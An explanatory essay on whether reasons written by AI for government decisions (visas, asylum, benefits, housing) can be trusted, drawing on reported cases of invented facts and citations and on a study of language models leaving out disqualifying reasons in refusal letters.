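# Whether the reasons an AI system gives for government decisions can be trusted

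## Why officials must give reasons, and how AI came to write them

An administrative decision is a public authority's ruling on a particular case, such as a visa application, a building permit, a tax bill or an unemployment claim. Seman, writing on AI in administrative proceedings, says such decisions grant rights, impose obligations or interfere with legally protected interests. The authority must usually also tell the person why it decided as it did, which lawyers call the duty to give reasons. In the European Union, the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights contain this duty, and national laws such as Germany's Administrative Procedure Act impose it on national authorities. The stated reasons are the text the authority sends out or keeps on file as the grounds for its decision. The record is the material the official could base the decision on: the application, the evidence and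 the notes.

The BC Ombudsperson, who handles complaints about public bodies in British Columbia, advises officials writing reasons to state the decision clearly, name the rules they used, explain how they applied those rules to the evidence, and tell the person how to seek a review and by when. That is a fair amount of writing for one refusal, and an office may issue thousands, but software can now do the writing. Whether people should trust the reasons it produces depends a good deal on what they want them for.

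### What reasons are for

Reasons help a claimant whose claim has failed decide whether to send a missing payslip, argue about the law or give up. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022) describes the EU duty to give reasons as a device that enables individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them. Judicial review examines whether a decision was lawful and does not decide the case afresh, so a judge who cannot see which facts and rules the official relied on has little to examine. Feasby's *Just Words* argues that the Canadian Supreme Court's *Vavilov* judgment, with its "culture of justification", made reasons central to administrative decision-making itself as well as to the courts' oversight of it.

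Having to give reasons also affects how officials decide. An official who must write down why a claim fails has to find out first whether it does. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes a circular effect in which officials who expect to justify a decision tend to make decisions they can justify, even if nobody ever asks them to. Writing slows them down, and they worry about what colleagues and reviewers will think.

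Giving reasons also shows respect. It treats the person as someone who can follow an argument and object to it, even when she has no appeal left. Kochan (2026) finds this idea in the American Declaration of Independence, whose drafters treated stating their reasons as a duty as well as a way to persuade.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add that reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority, since people more readily accept a decision that comes with an explanation. They argue that when a machine both decides and explains, the explanation does well only at making the decision easier to accept. In their view, the explanation does not improve the decision, because having to justify it puts no pressure on a prediction system, and a machine's explanation cannot express one person's respect for another.

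That seems too harsh about the right to challenge. A claimant who reads in a machine-written letter that her income was too high can still compare the figure with her payslips. But the argument about discipline is hard to answer. If the benefit came from working out the reasons, an office that hands over that work loses the benefit, even though its letters will look the same as before or better.

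### Decisions that need little explaining

Not every official act needs a detailed explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light, where a simple description of what happened is enough. His other example is an online application for a sport fishing licence, where the stakes are low. He accepts automated decisions in cases that are both simple and minor, provided the person can appeal to a human reasonably nearby and reasonably soon. He thinks such cases are relatively rare, and that most administrative actions need some rationale when the authority takes them.

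The law limits the duty to give reasons in similar ways. Section 121 of Germany's Fiscal Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Second Chapter. Administrative acts*, requires a statement of reasons only where the recipient needs one to understand the act. EU law requires less explanation where a decision follows a consistent practice.

Even simple decisions can be wrong, though. New York's red-light notices include a picture of the car, and the owner can view the evidence online, according to the City of New York's *Red light camera violations*. A picture is enough when the only question is what the car did, but it is less helpful when the mistake lies in the rule. Cameras that New York's transit authority fitted to buses reported legally parked cars, according to heise online's *Public transport AI in New York incorrectly shows hundreds of parking violations*. One person received ten tickets.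 The authority blamed programming errors, and the system was in a test phase that should have produced no fines. A photograph of each parked car would have been accurate, but to contest the ticket, the driver also had to know which parking rule the system had applied.

### Four ways AI enters the text

Offices automated their letters long before language models existed. Officials assembled refusals from standard blocks of text and added a few sentences for the individual case. A language model, an AI system trained to predict the next piece of text, can write the whole letter as continuous prose about one applicant. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, American administrative law requires policymakers to put their reasoning in writing, which is often slow and complicated work, while language models quickly produce convincing prose even on technical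 subjects. The Center for Progressive Reform, citing the US Government Accountability Office, reports that federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024. That count covers every kind of use, and refusal letters may be a small part of it.

What the machine contributes differs from office to office, and the differences decide where a reason can go wrong.

In the mildest arrangement, an official makes the decision and uses a model to summarise a long file beforehand or to turn notes into a letter afterwards. The official could still explain the decision if asked. The danger is that the model may change or omit something in the summary or the letter. If a summary leaves out a medical report, for example, an official who relies on it decides without that report.

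In other designs, fixed rules make the decision and a language model explains it. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch, 2025) sketches such a system for building permits. The applicant files standardised documents, one software component decides whether to grant the permit, and a language model receives the outcome and an instruction to write the decision and its explanation. If the deciding component is a set of programmed rules, one can look up the real ground for a refusal in the program, such as a house being too close to the property line, and compare it with the model's explanation.

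Statistical scores are harder to explain. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* examines AI-driven tax assessment and algorithmic fraud detection in welfare, among other uses. A scoring system learns from past cases which combinations of facts tended to go with fraud, for example, and gives each new file a score. The score may decide the outcome or only influence it, by determining whose file an investigator opens. Because the score combines many small weights, no single rule produces it. A separate method then estimates which facts raised the score. This estimate is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is made after the score and plays no part in producing it.

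Finally, a language model may recommend the outcome and supply the reasons in the same text. In the other version of Pesch's building-permit system, the model writes the decision freely, including the word "refused" or "granted". Nevada's employment department has planned something close to this for unemployment appeals, using a Google cloud service. According to Pasquale, the tool takes hearing transcripts and documentary evidence, recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and gives its own analysis. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs or revises it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would have to cover all of the referee's work, including reading.

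Pesch argues that in this last arrangement, an official who properly checks a draft adopts its reasons, so the model's workings explain only why the decision came faster. She thinks generated reasons cannot satisfy the duty to give reasons when no official is meaningfully involved. She concedes that outsiders will find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

### How a language model writes

Developers start with a large body of text, which they break into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers. In training, it predicts missing words in passages of text, and the training process adjusts its numbers to improve the predictions. Further training, on model answers or people's ratings, makes it better at responding to questions. To write a letter, the model takes the instruction and the file, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks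 one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature governs how often it picks a less likely token, which is one reason the same file can produce two different letters and occasionally two different outcomes. Grammar and official tone recur in millions of documents, so the model almost always reproduces them correctly, but a claimant's monthly income may appear in only one payslip. If the model writes 2,150 instead of 1,650, the sentence reads just as well, and nothing in the wording alerts the reader to the error.

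When officials wrote their own refusals, a detailed and well-ordered one meant that the official had probably read the file, because faking it was nearly as much work. That inference no longer holds. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* compares careless use of AI tools to taking policy advice from an overconfident taxi driver, who persuades largely by sounding authoritative. Another essay, *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI*, identifies a verification problem, in which officials have plenty of information but no way to check what it rests on. It recommends having the model retrieve source documents before it writes, and making checking a fixed institutional step. Retrieval helps by giving the model the right payslip, but the model still writes the sentence about it by prediction.

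Pesch draws a stronger conclusion, that the reasons stated in a generated decision always differ from the model's reasons for generating it. Word prediction doesn't justify "always", because it neither guarantees nor rules out that the stated reasons match whatever produced the outcome.

### Plausible, grounded, faithful, useful

People who ask whether an AI's reasons are "good" may mean any of four qualities. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, separates the first three. Reasons are plausible if readers find them clear and convincing. They are grounded if the record or a real source supports every claim of fact and law (Herrera calls this "truthful" and defines it similarly). They are faithful if they name what actually produced the decision. Finally, they are useful for recourse if they show the applicant a change they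 could make that would lead to a different decision.

Each of the four needs a different check. Anyone can judge plausibility by reading the letter. Checking groundedness requires the letter, the file and the law. Checking faithfulness requires access to the process that produced the decision, and checking recourse requires knowing what would happen next time. Official wording tends not to separate these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets Canada's federal rules for such decisions, calls for a meaningful explanation of "how and why" the system reached its decision. A letter could give a sound legal ground for the "why" and still get the "how" entirely wrong.

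In an invented case, Ruth Arden applies for a rent supplement. The scheme has three conditions: income under 1,800 a month, savings under 6,000, and a tenancy at least six months old. Her payslips show 1,650, her bank statement shows 7,200, and her lease is eight months old, so she fails only the savings condition. The authority, which uses an AI tool to recommend outcomes, sends her a refusal.

Suppose the authority writes that her income of 2,150 is over the limit, but the tool had counted a one-off tax refund of 500 as wages. This reason is plausible but ungrounded, because her payslips contradict it. It is still faithful, because the misread income did produce the refusal. It is also no use to her, because even if she gets the figure corrected, the savings rule will still disqualify her.

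Now suppose the letter cites her savings instead, with the right amount and the right rule. It would pass a check against the file. But an official runs the file again with her savings lowered to 3,000, and the tool still recommends refusal. When he restores the savings and changes only her street, it recommends approval. (Changing one fact and running the decision again is a counterfactual test.) Her address caused the refusal, perhaps because the tool was trained on old files in which refusals clustered on her street, a possibility Pesch raises for building permits. The letter is plausible and grounded but unfaithful. It also misleads her about recourse. She pays off a debt of 1,500, reapplies with savings of 5,700 and meets every condition, but the tool recommends refusal again.

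A faithful letter would have told her that the authority turned her down because she lives on Mill Street. That reason would have convinced nobody, and no rule of the scheme supports it. But she would have been much better off with that letter, because she would have known at once what to complain about.

Finally, suppose the tool works as it should, but her lease is four months old instead of eight. The tool checks savings first, finds 7,200, and stops. The letter about savings is now plausible, grounded and faithful. She pays off the debt and reapplies the following week, and the authority refuses her over the lease, which nobody had mentioned. The letter was faithful because it gave the condition that stopped the tool, but to act on it she needed to know every condition she had failed.

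## Reasons that get the facts or the law wrong

Ruth Arden could have used her payslips to disprove the letter that gave her income as 2,150. Ungrounded reasons should be easy to expose, since someone only has to compare a sentence with the file or look up a source. They still reach people, sometimes signed by an official who believed them.

### How errors get into the text

A language model told to describe an applicant's job will usually do so, even if the file contains little information about it. If the employer's letter is vague, the most likely next words are the duties that people with that job title usually have. These invented details are easy to miss because they tend to be typical of the job. For example, a reader is unlikely to question a statement that a cook prepared meals, even if this cook spent two years doing the accounts.

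Omissions are harder to find. Every summary leaves things out, and unless the instructions list the facts the legal test depends on, the model may omit one of them. An official can check each sentence of an interview summary against the transcript, find them all correct, and still not know that the claimant mentioned a second arrest on page 40. She would have to read the whole transcript to find that out, which the summary was meant to spare her.

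Details from another person's file enter the reasons through the material the model is given. A document retrieval tool may fetch the bank statement of someone with the same name, or an official may paste notes into a session that still holds the previous case. The model can then write about the wrong person as fluently as about the right one. The details are true of somebody, and the result can look like an ordinary clerical mix-up.

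Models invent sources in much the same way as they invent duties. A reference to an article has a fixed form, with authors, a title, a journal and a year, and a model can fill in each part with something plausible even if no such article was ever published. A catalogue search will show that an article does not exist, but checking whether a real article supports the claim takes longer because someone has to read it.

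### Honest reasons from a bad summary

An AI summary's mistakes can get into a decision letter even if an official writes every word of the letter. Suppose an asylum claimant tells his interviewer that the police detained him in 2019 and again in 2021, but the summary of the interview mentions only 2021. The official also has his written statement, which describes both arrests. She thinks he gave two different accounts, decides that he is not credible, and refuses his claim on that basis. The reasons in her letter are faithful, since the apparent contradiction is why she refused him, but they are ungrounded, because he described both arrests in the interview and the tool left one out.

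Asking the official about her reasons would not uncover this, since she would repeat them sincerely. Comparing the letter with the summary would not uncover it either, because the two agree. The claimant knows what he said, but he can correct her only if the letter specifies which two statements she thought conflicted, rather than just that his account lacked credibility.

Alota reports in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle* that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) confirms using AI and analytics for "generating officer summaries" and says these tools make no immigration decisions. The summary in the invented case also made no decision.

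### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter said that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which recounts the Toronto Star's report, the letter listed her duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done this work or claimed to.

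According to a notice in the letter, generative AI had supported the processing of the application but had not made or recommended the decision, and an officer had verified all the generated content. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in an immigration refusal. Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file.

That much is reasonably secure, although most of it traces back to one newspaper. How the duties got into the letter is less certain. Her lawyer said the AI had "hallucinated" them, meaning that the model made them up. But he also said he would love to see what the officer saw, so he was inferring the cause from the result. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, states this inference as fact in its headline, and so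 do some later news reports.

The duties could also have come from another applicant's file, or from a standard job description that a person or program retrieved under the wrong occupation code. Both explanations fit at least as well as pure invention, because the duties all belong to one trade, building industrial control panels, which is far from Adé's field. A model filling gaps in her own file would more likely have given her laboratory work. AI could have played a part in any of these errors, or in none.

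The department says that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI was not involved in the final decision. In July 2026 it said that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application (Jagannathan, *Canada says a human always decides your visa*). IRCC's briefing note for Parliament, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, describes a broader ban, which rules out tools such as ChatGPT even "in support of decision-making on client applications".

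These statements fit the notice only if processing an application and deciding it are separate activities. They can't have been very separate in this case, because IRCC refused Adé on the basis of the duties. If AI generated the text describing those duties, it shaped the decision even though an officer made it, and the officer's verification missed the error that led to the refusal. If the text was not generated, the notice may be literally true, but the department still has to explain how its staff mistook an immunologist for an electrical worker.

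Neither Powell's April column nor Jagannathan's July article reports a finding on the cause. The reopening shows that the department was willing to look again, but not that AI was at fault.

### Two asylum tools at the Home Office

A single letter can't show how often such errors happen. The best-documented example for judging their frequency is the UK Home Office, which uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Much of the recent information comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so its judgements need some caution, but it drew its facts from ministers' answers and letters and six responses to freedom of information requests.

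The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of an asylum interview for the official who will decide the claim. The Home Office gave it to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. All decision-makers have had the Asylum Policy Search tool since July 2025. It works like a chatbot, using the Home Office's country policy information to answer officials' questions about conditions in a country.

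Both tools write new text, which may leave out exceptions that an official using an ordinary search engine would see in the guidance. For example, the guidance might say that the police generally protect women from violent relatives, except in two provinces. If the generated answer gives only the general rule, an official may tell a woman from one of those provinces that she could have gone to the police. The official's letter to her would then misstate the country evidence, although the guidance was right.

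The Home Office tested the tools before the full rollout and published its evaluation in April 2025. According to Open Rights Group, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. Twenty-three percent of the caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries, and 5% were not confident in the accuracy of the policy search.

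These figures are useful but limited. The 9% covers both inaccuracies and omissions, and does not distinguish a wrong date from a missing account of torture. It includes only the faults that somebody noticed, and does not measure how many decisions would have come out differently without them. The confidence figures do not measure accuracy, since a caseworker can be entirely confident in a summary that omits the second arrest. The 5% for the policy search tool measures only confidence, so it cannot be used as an error rate.

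The most important fact about the pilot may be that the Home Office removed the faulty summaries. Open Rights Group reports, however, that in live use the department's specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. If the true error rate were still 9%, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty. The specialists would check three of the 1,000, and if they picked them at random, about three times in four they would see no faulty summary. Caseworkers would have to notice any faults in the other 997 themselves.

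Open Rights Group also says that spot checks of live summaries found a higher error rate than the pilot did. The strength of this evidence depends on how many summaries the Home Office checked and how it chose them. The group's claim that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries seems too strong given its own account of these checks. But checks on this scale can at most provide an estimate of how often the tool goes wrong, and cannot protect individual claimants. Claimants can't easily help find errors, because the Home Office does not tell them that AI has summarised their case.

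The Home Office has given its side mainly in replies to two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, who between them put eleven written questions to ministers and wrote them two letters. Open Rights Group says the department refused to provide key information, including the instructions it gives the models, details of staff training and how it tests the tools for quality. The department released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. The group found the replies contradictory on training, on testing and on how mature the tools are. This is an opponent's account, but the Home Office could publish the instructions and the results of its checks if it wanted to show that its summaries were sound.

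Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already in use in 2024. The 9% error rate is for one tool, with one set of instructions, summarising asylum interviews, and it depends on what the evaluators counted as an error. It shouldn't be quoted as the rate for AI summaries in general or for newer models. A newer model might invent much less and still leave out the second arrest, especially if the instructions ask for the same short summary. If the spot checks are right, the pilot figure didn't hold even for the same tool once every caseworker had it. An authority that changes its model has to measure the error rate again, and it can't assume in the meantime that the old problem has gone.

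### Studies that nobody wrote

Errors about sources can affect far more people when they support a policy. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The new funding notices required grantees to take an abstinence-only approach and teach "body literacy", which the department described as helping young people understand how their bodies work when healthy. HHS also cut off existing grants to about 50 organisations. Two counties and two sex-education and health groups sued.

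On 19 August Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, stopped the department from applying the policy until a final ruling, although his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) granted only part of what the plaintiffs asked for. In the accompanying opinion he discussed the seven articles the notices cited as research behind body literacy. According to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026), Cooper said two appeared to be entirely invented and three others were not in the journals the notices named.

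Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, checked the references one by one and reported her findings in a sworn declaration, which Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes. The three misplaced articles had real authors, who had published work with similar titles elsewhere. The plaintiffs tracked down those articles. One concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it for a claim about how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed methods of family planning, but the notices cited it to support the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

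Talmor was working for one side, but anyone with access to a library can repeat her check, and the judge relied on it. Crosscheck adds a plausible explanation of why the bad references clustered where they did. By law, three quarters of the programme's money must go to repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. But according to the funding notice, the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. So the department needed evidence for something that hardly anyone had taught, let alone evaluated. If someone asked a language model for supporting studies in that situation, it would probably make some up.

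But nobody has proved that this happened. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but that describes how they look, and he did not find, or need to find, that HHS had used AI. The department did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment on the case. HealthDay also mentions an earlier White House health report with 522 footnotes, in which the Post found several studies that did not exist and at least 21 dead links. Dead links prove little, since web pages move, but the nonexistent studies make an innocent explanation of the HHS references somewhat harder to believe. AI use is the most likely explanation for the two complete references to articles that nobody wrote. Careless copying from notes would explain the three references with real authors and the wrong journals nearly as well.

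The false references were only part of the case against the policy. Cooper wrote that the agency had offered "no explanation or evidence" for requiring abstinence-only strategies across the board, as quoted in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*. Real footnotes on body literacy would not have justified that requirement. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), the plaintiffs complained that the department had hardly defended the policy on its merits and had instead promised that a later look at the record would reveal proper reasoning. The record may still do so, and it may also show who wrote the footnotes and what tools they used. In late September, Cooper had not yet decided whether to restore the cancelled grants, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026).

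In two Minnesota cases the cause is much clearer. A court's *Order on Sanctions* (2025) found that AI had generated five case citations in a brief for Wright County, and that none referred to a real decision. In a lawsuit over the state's law on deepfakes, Hancock, an expert witness for the state, admitted that his declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in 'deepfakes' lawsuit* (2025). Both were court filings, not administrative decisions, but they show that a finding of fact or an admission by the person who used the tool can establish the cause.

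### A phantom judgment, perhaps without AI

Without evidence of that sort, a false source does not reliably show who or what produced it. In *Horvath v. Canada*, which the Federal Court of Canada decided on 3 November 2026, the false source was a judgment. In 2024, the Refugee Protection Division, which hears refugee claims for Canada's refugee board, had taken away the status of a Hungarian man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The government had learned that he had been convicted in Hungary of harassing his former partner. He said he had known nothing of the charge, and that the police force he once worked for had invented it in revenge.

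Canadian law denies refugee status to people who committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived. The case therefore depended on whether harassment counted as a serious crime. The division quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it did. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the division named no case and that Justice Angus Grant found no such sentence in any of the Federal Court's rulings.

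Grant said it would not have mattered if the division had quoted a real judgment and forgotten to name it. An accurate paraphrase of settled law without a citation would not have troubled him much either. But the division had centred its reasoning on an invented quotation that appeared to settle the question before it, so he sent the case back for a new decision.

The man's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, had every reason to look for faults in the decision, but he told Mach that he does not believe an AI tool was involved and that the question never came up in the proceedings. The government had given the division a large volume of case law, and he thinks the division misunderstood it and was careless. The board says it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions. That does not prove that every member complied, but the only reported fact that points to AI is the phantom quotation, which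 would probably make a reader of the American case suspect a chatbot. Grant called it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about.

False sources can also reach an official who has never used AI. Canadian officials told the Globe and Mail that some applicants' submissions now cite court rulings that do not exist, according to Western Standard's *Canada's immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims*. A tribunal member who copies such a citation without checking it would put an AI-fabricated ruling into reasons she wrote herself. A ban on AI for decision-makers would not prevent this, though there is no sign that it happened in *Horvath*.

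The origin of the quotation makes little difference to the person who lost his status, since the court could set the decision aside without knowing it. It matters more to a board that wants to prevent a similar error, because the board would retrain a careless member but withdraw a faulty tool.

### What would count as a fair comparison

*Horvath* also raises the question of how often officials get things wrong on their own, which is awkward for critics of AI-written reasons. Caseworkers leave things out too when they summarise a long interview at the end of the day, and the 9% figure from the Home Office's pilot doesn't show whether they leave out more or less than the tool does. Court cases don't provide an error rate for officials either, because they include only the decisions that somebody had the money and the will to challenge.

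Human-written reasons may not be good either. Cassandra Fultz, of the firm DF Immigration, told Jagannathan that she routinely sees Canadian refusals that don't address the applicant's evidence and give no reason except that the purpose of the trip is not consistent with a temporary stay. She thinks it hardly matters whether a person or a machine wrote them.

In a fair comparison, caseworkers and the tool would summarise the same interviews. Assessors who did not know whether a caseworker or the tool had written each summary would then check them all against the transcripts, counting serious errors separately from minor ones. Whole refusal letters could be tested the same way. None of the figures above comes from such a test, so they can't show whether AI makes reasons more or less accurate.

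Even if caseworkers and AI tools made errors at the same rate, the errors would affect different groups of claimants. A caseworker who tends to overlook second arrests harms only the claimants whose files she handles. Open Rights Group says the Home Office uses its tools in every asylum decision. If the summarisation tool tends to drop second arrests, it will do so across the whole country, even in the files of careful caseworkers. The Home Office could fix such a fault everywhere with one change to the tool's instructions, but someone would first have to compare enough summaries with the transcripts to notice it.

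## When fixed rules decide and a language model explains

An office can avoid many of these errors if a program applies coded eligibility rules and a language model only writes the letter, as in the first of Pesch's building-permit systems. The program always gives the same answer for the same facts, and the office can check every letter against the rules that led to the refusal. But a letter can pass that check and still mislead an applicant if several rules each disqualified her and the model named only one.

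Programs that apply fixed rules are older than language models, and people without technical training have always found their output hard to read. *Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (2023) describes an attempt to fix that. CrossJustice, a legal system written in the programming language Prolog, works out how the law applies to a case, and GPT-4 puts the system's reasoning into plain language. In the eligibility engine that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes, a language model instead reads the legislation and drafts the rules as code. Separate software applies the rules, and each rule is linked to the clause it came from.

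With that link, an official can trace a refusal back to a rule and from there to the law. But the engine's own developers wrote the paper, and a link doesn't prove that the model translated the clause correctly. If the model coded a limit of $100,000 as $10,000, the program would consistently refuse families who qualify. Even if the code is correct, the letter can still contain errors.

### One true reason out of two

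The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sets the conditions for public housing. One regulation, *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* in eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, bars any family whose net assets exceed $100,000, a limit HUD adjusts every year. It also bars a family that owns a suitable home and has the legal right to live in it and sell it, with some exceptions. Either fact is enough for a refusal because, according to eCFR, applicants must meet every eligibility requirement.

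Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave these rules to Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, along with an invented application from a family that had too many assets and owned a suitable home. The model wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right paragraph. It added that this ruled out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". All of that is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the authority will refuse it again because of the home.

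According to FindLaw, the housing authority must promptly tell an ineligible applicant the basis for its decision and offer an informal hearing on request. This family would have little reason to ask for one because it knows its assets were too high.

The paper gives an exact condition for when a letter avoids this problem. Call a set of facts a reason if those facts are enough for a refusal whatever else is in the file, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. The family's case has two reasons:

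R₁ = {assets over the limit}
R₂ = {owns a suitable home}

Let C be the facts that the letter cites and that the family could change while still applying for the same thing. Some change to the cited facts will get the family in if, and only if, C includes at least one fact from every reason. In symbols:

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

To see why, take the letter that cites only the assets. However the family changes its assets, it still owns the home, which is enough for a refusal. The same is true of any letter that misses a reason completely. A letter that cites both the assets and the home leaves out only the family's income and its clean record. If these forced a refusal by themselves, they would contain a third reason, and there are only two. So some change to the assets and the home must lead to approval, and here it is having assets under the limit and no suitable home.

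Arunkumar V calls a letter that meets this condition "recourse-valid" and claims no new theory, because the mathematics comes from earlier work on diagnosis and formal explanation. The same condition explains Ruth Arden's last letter, which cited her savings but left out her four-month lease.

A letter doesn't always have to cite every fact. Under the food assistance rules in the paper, a student can be ineligible because she is enrolled at least half-time and meets no exemption. These two facts form one reason, so changing either one removes it. Reasons can also overlap. If three rules each block a computer user partly because he is not on a project team, joining the team removes all three blocks.

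### What twenty models wrote

Arunkumar V tested how often language models meet this condition. The study is a single-author preprint, so other researchers need to check its numbers, but its design is unusually clear. It uses simplified versions of seven real rule systems. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control what computer users or programs may do. Each simplified version has few enough combinations of facts that a program can check them all and find every reason for every refusal.

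Arunkumar V drew 60 refusals from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with only one, for a total of 420. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals, although the larger models were given only the 210 with several reasons. The standard instruction was to write two to four sentences for an internal log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing them could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V checked 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 95% of them. Most of the disagreements made the models look slightly better than they were.

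The rules alone show that in six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of refusals with at least two reasons had no single reason that would have been enough to cite. In the seventh, the reasons overlap, and any one of them was enough.

The study counts every combination of facts equally, so a family with four separate problems counts as much as a family with one. These percentages therefore don't describe real applicants. Only 12 of the 2,304 combinations qualify under the public housing rules, but that doesn't show how many families a real housing office turns away. An authority would have to check its own files to find out how many of its applicants fail several conditions.

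The models' results depend less on this, because they describe cases in which an applicant does have several problems. Eleven small models, which anyone can download and run on modest hardware, wrote recourse-valid explanations in 23% to 70% of such cases. Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 92% to 99%. An authority that wants to keep applicants' files on its own computers may well choose a small model, whose explanations would be valid less often.

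All of the models did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the average share of recourse-valid explanations for each group.

| Independent reasons | Small models, standard instruction | Small models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

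The last row rests on only 34 cases, so small differences in it mean little, but the decline is large in every column.

### Why checking for truth misses the problem

An office would naturally test its letters by checking whether the stated reasons are true. The study measured how often such a check rated an explanation that offered a way out of the refusal above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.50. Checking whether the small models had named a rule that really applied scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason, but 0.49 on refusals with several.

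An applicant refused for a single reason only needs the letter to name it correctly. When there are two reasons, a letter can name a real one without helping the applicant reverse the refusal, so checking for a real reason passes both useful and useless letters. Arunkumar V found 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of them, changing what the explanation cited could not reverse the refusal. Asking a language model whether the reasons were correct worked little better than checking for a true reason, though the best of three models scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

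Different models also tend to leave out the same reasons. In a separate test with invented rules for AI agents, five small models often named just one of several valid reasons. Any two of them picked the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% expected by chance. The same kinds of applicants would therefore keep getting the misleading letters.

### Better instructions and their limits

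The easiest improvement is to ask the model for every rule that caused the refusal. Adding one sentence to the instruction raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The commercial models gained at most 5 points because their scores were already high. However, small models also listed more facts unrelated to the refusal, so applicants might spend time on problems they don't have.

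Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also raised the scores of four open models, from 40–77% to 89–99%. For two of these models, combining reasoning with the request for every rule brought scores to 97% or 98%, and to 84–90% in cases with at least four reasons.

Asking the model to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. For three small models, it changed the results by between −6 and +2 points. Letting models address the applicant at any length helped more, mostly because they could mention more.

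Even these figures are generous, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't recommend that change. A letter could mention both the assets and the home, then advise the family only to spend its savings. So Arunkumar V also made exactly the changes the models suggested and ran the rules again. When asked what should change, the three small models made usable suggestions in 81% to 86% of their explanations, but following those suggestions led to approval in only 17% to 21%. When 13 models wrote to the applicant at whatever length they liked, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations.

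No real applicants took part, so the study can't show how people would respond. Some would phone the office and learn about the second problem, but others might give up after the first letter, and the study would not count that as a failure.

### Short notices and complete lists

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, and researchers criticised their explanations before language models wrote any. The law requires a lender to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. The official guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

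A notice refusing someone a loan can list important facts that would not get them the loan if they changed. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls these "reasons without recourse". The paper studies statistical credit models, whose explanations have other problems too, but one of its points also applies to fixed rules. If no single change would reverse the refusal, either nothing will help or the applicant must change several facts together. In the second case, the paper suggests warning the applicant against treating the facts separately.

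A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, and is meant to be more practical than a list of principal reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes looking for the smallest such change, but adds that several alternatives will often be more informative. For the housing family, the smallest change that works includes both the assets and the home, so a program that searched the rules properly would have found both. The small models failed because they wrote something that looked like a counterfactual explanation without doing that search.

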